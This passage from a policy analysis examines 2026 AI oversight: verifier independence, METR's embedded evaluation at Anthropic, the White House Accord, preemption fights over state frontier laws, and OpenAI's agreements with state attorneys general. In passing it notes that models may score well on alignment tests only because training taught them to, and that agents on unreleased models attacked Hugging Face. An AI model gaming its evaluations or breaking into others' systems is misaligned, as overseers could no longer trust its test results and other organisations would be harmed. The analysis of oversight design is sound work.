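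The regulator could close a factory or have its water and electricity cut off, so an honest report was a threat to a heavy polluter. Honest auditors would probably have achieved much less without those powers. The researchers also changed several rules together, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from random assignment rather than the fee, the repeat measurements or the bonus.

### How much of this works for AI

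Central payment should work well for AI verifiers too. A levy on developers, like the one that funds New York's new office, could fund every verifier, so no developer could withhold the fee. The FRONTIER Act would also allow repeat measurements by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. A regulator could also give verifiers test models with planted flaws and pay more to those who found the flaws.

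Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of factories and plenty of auditors who could use the same instruments. There are only about half a dozen frontier developers, and few organisations can test whether a model deceives its developer. A team that specialises in biological weapons cannot simply replace one that studies loss of control. Many of these experts also know people at the developers or may want to work there later, which could tempt them to be lenient even if they are paid centrally. Any new verifier would need months to understand a company's systems, so frequent rotation would waste much of the available expertise. A regulator could instead choose a suitable verifier for a fixed term of several years. This would be less random than in Gujarat, but the developer still would not choose its own verifier.

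The largest difference is in what auditors can measure. An auditor in Gujarat compared a reading with a legal limit, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled method exists for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training has taught a model to do well on those tests. Cotra worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it.

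She is right about the hardest questions, because without a reliable test even an honest verifier can be badly wrong, whoever pays it. But much of a verifier's work is more ordinary, such as establishing whether a company ran the tests it promised, who can copy the model's weights, and whether anyone monitors the agents that write the company's code. Central payment and repeat checks could improve the answers to those questions now.

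### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

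Anthropic also named SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is an odd choice by that standard, since it and Anthropic formed a joint business group in 2025 to help companies adopt Claude. METR takes no payment from Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR received only free use of Anthropic's models for an assessment that took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks.

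Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) points out in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the terms in place before October, which let Anthropic block publication, though Anthropic did not block the review.

Anthropic can still remove non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR may tell readers that Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depends on it. The public therefore learns METR's conclusions but cannot check most of the reasoning behind them.

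In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the speed-up exceeded that factor. METR, which had read both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had no power to make Anthropic act on that opinion.

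No statute requires Anthropic to keep embedded evaluators, so the company could end its arrangement with METR. Gyges (2026) made this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a month before the new publication terms, writing that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. Gyges added that METR has too few staff and is socially too close to the industry, since it shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies. The new terms do not resolve any of these objections.

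Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside some banks. But a bank cannot remove its supervisors, and corruptly obstructing them is a federal crime, while METR depends on the companies' goodwill. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this influenced the design of the exercise. For example, companies had a "silent exit option", which presumably let them withdraw without METR announcing it.

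### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The agreement had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the following, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

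| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Apply a minimum set of internal standards to those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have a committee of independent directors review its compliance |

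The controls are meant to stop models from getting into "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

The Accord is neither a statute nor a regulation, and the new deadlines have not changed that. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which calls the agreement "nonbinding". Missing a deadline therefore breaks no law, but a company might break one by falsely telling customers or shareholders that it had complied. If a large developer wrote the commitments into its published safety framework, California's attorney general could enforce them under SB 53 until the company rewrote the framework.

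Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, since an external audit is more than self-policing. But each company selects its own auditor, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would profit from an accreditation rule, but her question is a good one. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force. If it did, it would need to settle who may serve as an auditor and what a company must do after a bad report.

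### A verifier dismissed in the fifth month

Suppose the FRONTIER Act is in force. A very large developer's verifier filed a favourable report in January, and its next one is due in July. In June the verifier asks for the records of an internal AI system, and its questions make clear that it will soon judge the company's monitoring inadequate. The company's leaders want to keep using the system.

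They could first restrict access to the records by calling them trade secrets. If a court later treated the refusal as one continuing violation, a month of refusal would cost at most about $30 million, little more than a tenth of the $280 million gain in the earlier example. The verifier would have to mention the missing records in its July report, and the attorney general could ask a court to order access, but the company would have gained time.

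Dismissing the verifier would be easier. The bill's rules on verification do not forbid a developer to replace one licensed verifier with another. The leaders would have to act quickly, because the verifier would have to report within seven days of deciding that its January finding no longer held. The bill does not make clear whether a verifier dismissed before reaching that decision would still have to report its suspicions. The new verifier could take up to six months to produce its first report. The Under Secretary could order an immediate assessment, but might not know that anything was wrong.

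Under the Accord, the leaders would not even need to find a licensed replacement. Anthropic could likewise end METR's access, and METR's best response would be to publish what it could.

Six terms would defeat these moves:

1. The regulator appoints the verifier from a licensed pool, after excluding those with conflicts of interest.
2. The verifier serves a fixed term. The company can remove it early only for a stated cause and with the regulator's consent, and it keeps its access until a successor has the same.
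3. The company pays the full fee in advance, into a fund that the regulator controls.
4. A departing verifier must send the regulator a closing report within days, listing its unfinished findings and every request the company refused.
5. The verifier keeps secure copies of its evidence where the company cannot delete them.
6. Approval expires. Without a current favourable report, the developer may not release a stronger model or start using one internally, and must suspend any use that the verifier had questioned.

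American securities law already requires a version of the closing report. A listed company can change its financial auditor, but it must announce the change within four business days and disclose any serious recent disagreements with the former auditor. It must also ask that auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account.

These terms would also remain in force if investors replaced the board, since the new directors would inherit the same verifier. Investors could try to influence the verifier instead, by buying a stake in it or becoming its largest customers for other work. The conflict-of-interest rules should therefore cover a developer's major shareholders as well as the developer.

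Letting approvals expire would do the most to change the leaders' incentives, because obstructing the verifier would then delay the model they wanted to use. It would also give a few experts the power to halt a company by being slow, mistaken or hostile. The developer would therefore need a quick way to appeal to the regulator, which could extend an approval for a few weeks if the verifier was at fault, but not if the company had withheld the records.

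## How AI statutes are weakened, and how they can be protected

If a statute prevents leaders from dismissing a verifier, they and investors can still try to weaken the statute. They can lobby against the bill before it passes, ask Congress to override the law, challenge it in court, deprive the responsible agency of money or independence, persuade officials not to enforce the law, or wait for it to expire. Companies, investors and the Trump administration have already tried several of these methods against state AI laws.

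### Weakening a bill before it takes effect

California's legislature first passed a frontier safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Before the final vote, partly at Anthropic's suggestion, legislators removed a proposed new agency and much of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He signed a milder bill, SB 53, exactly a year later.

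New York's RAISE Act was weakened after legislators passed it in June 2025. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it later, which gives companies a second chance to lobby. The version that passed had higher penalties and a ban, much like California's original one, on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act dropped the ban, which would have bound even a developer that rewrote its own safety framework. In both states, a limit on what developers may release was replaced by rules about what they must publish and report.

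Lobbying is cheap compared with what it can save. If a rule blocked a $280 million gain, as in the earlier example, an $8 million campaign to remove it would be worth the cost with a 3% chance of success.

### Political money in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 supporters of light regulation launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It wants a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Safety laws face opposition from both investors and AI developers, and the network's largest donors include people from both groups. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the biggest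 donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. Leading the Future's spending may have contributed to his defeat, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and did not oppose regulation.

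After that race the networks became cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed election filings and found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost. Leading the Future began with around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

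The money can still do harm. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry's committees owe much of their influence to legislators' fear of them, and that their losses have reduced that fear. The same is probably true of the AI industry's committees. But a state legislator deciding whether to sponsor a safety bill may remember the $8.1 million better than the November results, and Public First may not be able to spend $15 million on every legislator who sponsors one.

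### Attempts to displace state law

Congress can expressly preempt state law in a statute. A court can also find that a federal law implicitly preempts a state law if a company cannot obey both or if the state law obstructs the federal one. No federal statute yet regulates frontier AI safety, so state laws have little to conflict with.

Opponents of state AI regulation first tried Congress, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the funding from a federal broadband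 programme. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one relies on the threat of lawsuits and lost funding.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, followed in July 2026 with a proposed policy statement. The statement described a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the FTC were right about Colorado's act, which dealt with discrimination by AI systems, its theory would hardly apply to SB 53, which does not set requirements for a model's outputs.

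By then Colorado had weakened its own act. The Justice Department and xAI had both sued over it, and on 14 May, before any court had ruled on either suit, the governor signed a replacement based on giving notice to consumers. EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits were not the only cause, since the governor had wanted changes since he signed the original act in 2024, but they show that a challenger may get much of what it wants without a judgment.

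Only Congress can reliably displace the state laws, and Obernolte and Trahan have sponsored two drafts that would do so in different ways. One, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, would for three years preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that this could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft's own duties on transparency and audits would also expire after three years. Preemption normally doesn't repeal a state law, so the law could take effect again once the preemption ended. But if a later Congress renewed the preemption and let the federal duties lapse, developers would be free of both those duties and the preempted state laws.

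In the July 2026 text, the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause has no expiry date. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing any rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, so the California attorney general's nuisance claim against OpenAI would probably survive.

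Three features of this clause matter for a state that wants to keep its law:

- The bill does not define "new". California could argue that SB 53 came first and so imposes nothing new. A developer would answer that every duty missing from federal law is new.
- The clause protects every company that builds or owns an AI model, while the bill's duties apply only to frontier developers. A small company that cheaply reproduced a dangerous ability could escape both federal duties and state disclosure rules.
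- The three areas do not obviously include a waiting period like the one in California's SB 27. States would lose their disclosure rules and could not make a developer obtain approval before a release, but they might still be able to forbid certain conduct outright.

Trahan changed direction on 19 November, releasing a summary of a revised bill that would use "floor preemption", meaning it would override state laws weaker than the federal one but keep those that are more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full text.

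By the end of November, no federal statute had displaced the frontier laws, and neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

### One national standard, or states as well

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that preempting state AI laws in favor of one standard would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. Of that, $561 billion would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The association also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131.

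Most of the AI laws in those totals have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The three frontier laws are so similar that a developer can meet most of their requirements with one framework. The better arguments for preemption concern expertise and security. Federal agencies can compare a test result with classified intelligence about foreign weapons programmes, which a state emergency office cannot do. Every office that stores confidential summaries of a model's dangers is another target for spies. A state that ordered a halt to training could affect a national military advantage that it has no responsibility for.

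These arguments support a strong federal regulator and a single secure place for sensitive reports, but they do not justify barring states from acting when the federal regulator does nothing. American banking is a cautionary example. In January 2004, shortly before the worst years of subprime lending, the federal agency that supervises national banks declared that many state laws against predatory lending did not apply to those banks. After the financial crisis, Congress narrowed the agency's power to preempt state law and expressly let states go beyond federal rules on consumer finance.

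Differences between state laws also produce evidence about which rules work. If the yearly audits in Illinois find problems that companies' own reports missed, Congress will have a reason to require audits too. But states must publish enough detail to allow comparison, and anonymised yearly reports may not be enough.

Floor preemption keeps most of these advantages, but somebody has to decide which law is more protective. If a state demands faster incident reports than federal law but accepts less detail, a judge could find either law more protective. Congress could avoid the question by letting every state rule stand unless a company could not obey both it and the federal rule. Developers would sometimes have to file two reports, but that burden is small compared with the benefit of a second enforcer.

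### Five challenges in court

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a government may still require a business to publish purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services, if the rule serves a reasonable purpose and is not unduly burdensome. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California applied a much stricter test to a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. It found that those reporting requirements probably violated the First Amendment.

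A developer would compare a catastrophic risk assessment to those reports, because it contains judgements on a disputed subject. California would reply that SB 53 lets the company describe its own practices in its own words. The public summaries of risk are probably the part of the law most vulnerable to challenge, and the reports of actual incidents are probably the least vulnerable. A legislature could limit the damage with a fallback clause. If a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, the clause would require the company to file it confidentially and still obey it.

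A second challenge concerns trade between states. Because the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, courts strike down state laws that discriminate against businesses from other states, and occasionally laws whose burdens on trade clearly exceed their local benefits. The Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), upholding California's ban on the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens even though almost all of the affected farms were in other states. The frontier laws treat local and outside developers alike, and publishing a framework costs little, so this challenge looks weak. It would be stronger against another state's order to stop training in a Texas data centre.

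The third challenge affects federal regulators. For forty years, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice, and federal judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. If the Secretary of Commerce stopped a model under the FRONTIER Act and the company disputed that its risk was "imminent", the Secretary's reading of the word would not bind the court. But Congress can still explicitly leave a choice to an agency, so the Under Secretary's power to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks should be much safer from this kind of challenge. State courts follow their own rules on when to defer to agencies.

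In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a person accused of securities fraud has a right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties, so the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose them through its own judges. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because the attorney general would have to sue for penalties in an ordinary court, though a jury trial could take years. The emergency order is not a penalty and would not have to wait for a jury. The federal right to a civil jury does not apply in state courts, though state law provides similar rights.

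The last challenge is to the limits on a president's power to dismiss regulators. Congress has often allowed presidents to remove regulatory commissioners only for neglect or misconduct. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without alleging either, and in *Trump v. Slaughter* his administration argued that such limits are unconstitutional. The Supreme Court let the dismissal stand while it considered the case. Only two commissioners took part when the FTC, which has five seats, voted on its preemption statement in July 2026.

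The FRONTIER Act offers no such protection. The president can dismiss the Secretary of Commerce at any time, and the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. A president who wanted to prevent stop orders would only need a Secretary who agreed. The president cannot dismiss California's attorney general or the head of New York's financial regulator, which may be the best reason to keep state officials involved.

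### When officials cannot or will not act

An agency can become weaker even if its statute doesn't change. Congress designed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to draw its money from the Federal Reserve so that legislators could not cut off its funding each year. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, a Trump appointee, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. The administration then tried to dismiss most of the staff. In July Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. Independent funding could not protect the bureau from its own head, and had kept it safe from hostile legislators only while they lacked a majority.

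Capture, in which officials come to share the industry's view, is less visible. It may happen because they depend on the industry's experts or hope to work there. The FRONTIER Act would make it easy for a captured regulator to help the industry, by letting the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending above which the bill applies. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so the computing threshold would need to fall to keep covering such models.

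Even a clear law that the courts have upheld may go unenforced. In April 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump then repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and TikTok remained available for the year or so before a deal closed in January 2026. App stores and hosting companies faced penalties of up to $5,000 per user, but only the attorney general could seek them, and American courts rarely force an official to bring a case.

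A sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date, gives opponents another chance to defeat the law. They need majorities in both houses and usually the president's signature to repeal a law, but they only have to block its renewal to let it expire. However, sunsets force legislators to revisit a law that may be out of date, which is an advantage in AI. A compulsory review every three years, with the duties continuing until the legislature changed them, would have most of that benefit without the risk of the law lapsing.

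### Drafting a law that survives

The most important duties and definitions belong in the statute, because regulations are easier to undo. Congress can cancel a recent federal regulation by simple majorities if the president signs the resolution, and the agency may not then issue a similar one without new legislation. Careful wording matters more since *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. The July text of the FRONTIER Act repeatedly refers to lettered subsections of its definitions, although the definitions are numbered. A judge would probably overlook that mistake, but would find it harder to settle what "new" or "imminent" means.

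Having several enforcers would have solved the TikTok problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opt in could sue very large developers for violating the rules on verification. But if the federal attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait, and it could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. An administration friendly to the developer could therefore file a weak case and settle it for very little. States would be safer if they could join the federal case and ask the judge to reject an inadequate settlement. They would also need a right to enforce the Secretary's emergency orders, which the bill gives only to the federal attorney general.

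A private right of action lets people outside government sue, so officials cannot block enforcement by declining to act. The organisations that sued five AI companies in November 2026 have no such right under SB 53. Critics reasonably fear many weak cases, and federal courts normally require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury, which is difficult before a disaster. The Clean Air Act, which has allowed citizens' suits since 1970, offers a workable model. Citizens generally have to give the government 60 days' notice before suing, and cannot sue if it is already "diligently" prosecuting the violation. A similar rule could let qualified groups ask a state court to order a developer to publish a missing report or follow its framework. Excluding damages would discourage speculative claims.

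Fees on developers, like those that fund New York's new office, protect a regulator from a hostile budget committee. Given the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's experience, the statute should also set the fee by formula, make its collection automatic and require the agency to keep a minimum number of technical staff. Even then, officials may do little with the money. Duties that take effect without a regulator's decision address this weakness.

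### Automatic triggers in American banking

In the 1980s, American regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover. Many took greater risks with depositors' money, and taxpayers paid more than $120 billion. In 1991 Congress responded with prompt corrective action, rules that limit regulators' discretion as a bank's capital falls. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and their insurer do. The table shows the simplest capital test, which compares capital with the bank's total assets. Banks must also pass tests that weight assets by risk.

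| Category | Capital as a share of assets | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to under 5% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | The bank must submit a recovery plan, normally within 45 days, limit its growth and stop paying dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Senior executives get no bonuses or pay rises without approval, and the regulator must impose at least one stronger measure, such as new directors |
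| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less, on a narrower measure of capital | The regulator must take the bank out of its owners' control within 90 days, unless it and the deposit insurer agree that something else would work better |

Under these rules, investors lose dividends, and executives lose bonuses and perhaps their jobs, without anyone having to prove that the bank is about to fail.

The evidence on their success is mixed. The economists Aggarwal and Jacques found in 2001 that banks had raised their capital in response, without taking more risk. But after the 2008 financial crisis, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that whenever a bank went through the process because of falling capital and then failed, the insurance fund still lost money. A bank's capital often doesn't fall until long after it has made its bad loans. Silicon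 Valley Bank was still in the top category when it collapsed in March 2023, because the capital calculation ignored much of the fall in the value of its bonds.

Regulators also found ways around the rules. In May 2008 a senior official let the Californian lender IndyMac count $18 million it had just received as if it had arrived by the end of March. This kept IndyMac in the top category on paper, but the lender failed in July. The public learned of the backdating because the 1991 law requires an inspector general to investigate whenever a failure causes a large loss to the insurance fund.

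The triggers limited what regulators could do once the numbers were bad, but did less to ensure that the numbers were timely and accurate. This is a serious problem for AI, which has no accepted equivalent of a capital ratio. A law that halted any model above a certain "danger score" would encourage developers to train models to score lower without necessarily making them safer.

Simpler facts would make better triggers, such as an overdue verifier's report, a promised test that did not take place, or an agent breaking into another company's systems. The consequences could increase in stages, as they do for banks. If a report is 30 days late, the developer might be barred from new releases, and after 60 days it might also be barred from using the newest model in AI research. Executives' bonuses could stop at the first stage.

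A verifier's referral of an imminent catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act could also serve as a trigger. The bill lets the Secretary of Commerce do nothing about such a referral. Congress could instead make the referral automatically suspend the model for ten days unless the Secretary lifted the suspension in a signed, public decision. At the rate in the earlier example, a ten-day delay to a release would cost the developer about $93 million, so some verifiers might hesitate to make a referral that could prove a false alarm. But a Secretary under pressure from the company could no longer help it by failing to act, and would have to take public responsibility for letting the model run.

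Leaders and investors would then focus on getting waivers. As in banking, a waiver should require the agreement of a second body, ideally one appointed by a different official, and should expire after a few weeks. An inspector general should also have to investigate after every serious incident and publish what the regulator knew and which exceptions it had granted.

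## Enforceable agreements with state attorneys general, tested on OpenAI

A state attorney general can sometimes get one company to accept duties that no legislature has imposed on its industry. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did this in October 2025, when OpenAI needed them not to oppose its restructuring. Opponents cannot undo such an agreement through a legislative vote, but the attorney general who signed it, or a successor, can ignore a breach or agree to end it.

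### Why a charity's assets gave two states leverage

A charity has no owners who could sue its directors for misusing its assets, and its beneficiaries are usually too numerous or too vaguely defined to do so. American law therefore lets the state attorney general act for the beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general has this role because OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated there, and California's has it because that state's charity law also covers out-of-state nonprofits that operate or hold assets in California.

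OpenAI's nonprofit had pledged its assets irrevocably to its mission. The most valuable of these were control of the for-profit business and a right to all profits above a cap. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control and leave the nonprofit to run charitable projects in fields such as health and education. Either attorney general could have asked a court to block the plan.

The attorneys general may not have needed to win a lawsuit. *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete, suggests that OpenAI might have had to repay $26.6 billion to investors if the restructuring had failed. A long lawsuit could therefore have hurt the company almost as much as a defeat. OpenAI also had some leverage, since its executives were telling the press that the company might leave California.

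In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. In September, Attorneys General Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware wrote to OpenAI's board about ChatGPT's effects on children and other users. Bonta said the pending review gave OpenAI a further incentive to change the product (Insurance Journal, 2025).

The states lost most of this leverage once they let the restructuring go ahead. They would also find it hard to gain similar leverage over Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX, because no charity controls those companies.

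### What happens when a company breaks its word

An attorney general can record a company's promises in several ways, which differ mainly in what happens after a breach.

| Document | What it is | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | A written agreement, which binds like a contract only if its wording shows that the parties meant it to | The attorney general must sue, prove the breach and ask a court to order compliance |
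| Statement of no objection | One official's declaration that the state will not challenge a transaction on certain conditions | The state may object after all and sue under charity law, but the transaction may be hard to undo |
| Consent order | An order that a company accepts to settle a case | The enforcer need only prove a breach of the order, and can usually seek a penalty for each violation |
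| Court judgment | A judge's binding decision, after a trial or a settlement | The judge can hold the company in contempt, with rising fines and jail for those responsible |

California signed a memorandum of understanding and Delaware issued a statement of no objection. Neither document sets a penalty for a breach.

California's memorandum looks like a contract. It opens its terms with "It is therefore agreed", names a court for disputes and does not let either side withdraw alone. However, it calls most of those terms "Representations", so OpenAI could argue that some of them only describe its plans. A judge would probably enforce the clearer promises, but resolving that argument would take time.

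### The California memorandum

The California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed the memorandum with OpenAI's nonprofit on 27 October 2025. The nonprofit's power comes from a special class of shares, Class N. As long as it holds them, paragraph 2 gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and also lets it remove them. Paragraph 7 lets it veto changes to the company's stated mission and governance guidelines, a sale of the company or its material assets, and the issue of most new shares that would carry a vote on directors.

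These terms are fairly strong against investors. Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but only the nonprofit can choose the replacements. The nonprofit held about 26% of the shares at the restructuring, so if every share carried one vote, removing a director over its opposition would have required about 90% of the other votes. That figure would fall to about 83% if new share issues reduced the nonprofit's stake to 20%.

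Paragraph 8 requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, in matters of safety and security. This is stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance the two, but it does not require directors to be cautious. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director may sincerely believe that humanity benefits most if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals. A court would find it hard to distinguish that belief from a wish to please investors.

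Under paragraphs 9 to 11, the company must sign a contract giving the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but may attend board meetings and receives everything board members regularly receive.

The full extent of these powers depends on a September 2024 board resolution, which Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking OpenAI to publish two years later. It is also unclear whether the committee can stop training or internal use. The memorandum lets it require measures "up to and including" halting a release, and OpenAI could argue that anything more drastic exceeds the committee's authority. The question matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on models OpenAI had not released.

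Under paragraph 19, the nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, a material cut to the rights of the Class N shares or a move of either headquarters out of California. Under paragraph 20, the nonprofit must pay for the experts who review such a change. An incomplete notice does not start the 21 days, so the attorney general could delay a deal by asking for missing facts. Once 21 days have passed after a complete notice, the nonprofit may go ahead unless a court stops it.

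Paragraph 24 sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Paragraph 27 allows termination only if both parties agree, so OpenAI cannot end the memorandum alone. However, an attorney general friendly to OpenAI could agree to end it without asking a judge or telling the public in advance.

Delaware's conditions are nearly the same. They include notice of significant governance changes, though the department's summary does not specify how many days. Delaware law also governs the duties of both boards, so Jennings could challenge the nonprofit's directors even over conduct her conditions do not mention.

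### How the nonprofit could lose control lawfully

Suppose investors want the Class N shares gone before OpenAI goes public, and offer the nonprofit $50 billion of ordinary shares in exchange. The memorandum expressly leaves the decision to the nonprofit's board, most of whose members also sit on the company's board.

The exchange would presumably count as a change of control, so the attorney general would get 21 days' notice. He would then have to persuade a court that the directors were betraying the mission. They would answer that $50 billion could do more for humanity than votes they rarely use. The attorney general might still win, but he would rely on the general law of fiduciary duty, because the memorandum does not forbid the exchange.

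If the attorney general lost, the powers in paragraphs 2 and 7 would end with the shares. He might also be unable to enforce the rest of the memorandum against the company, because it names only him and the nonprofit as parties. The nonprofit can make the company comply while it controls the company, but after leaving that control, the company could argue that it had never promised California anything.

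OpenAI's executives would find it easier to get their way through the safety committee, which is part of the same nonprofit board. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but not before it replaces the members. Executives with enough allies on the board could therefore get a more compliant committee without changing its authority. The memorandum names Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as the first chair but does not protect him from removal.

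### What defenders and critics make of the deal

The agreement's defenders compare it with OpenAI's December 2024 proposal, which would have left the nonprofit without control. Senator Chris Coons' office praised the agreement for keeping a nonprofit in charge while leaving the company flexible enough to compete (*Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). Even Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the opposition, told Obsolete that the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases were "silver linings". Not For Private Gain adds that the attorneys general can now enforce specific promises, such as a yearly public report, as well as general duties.

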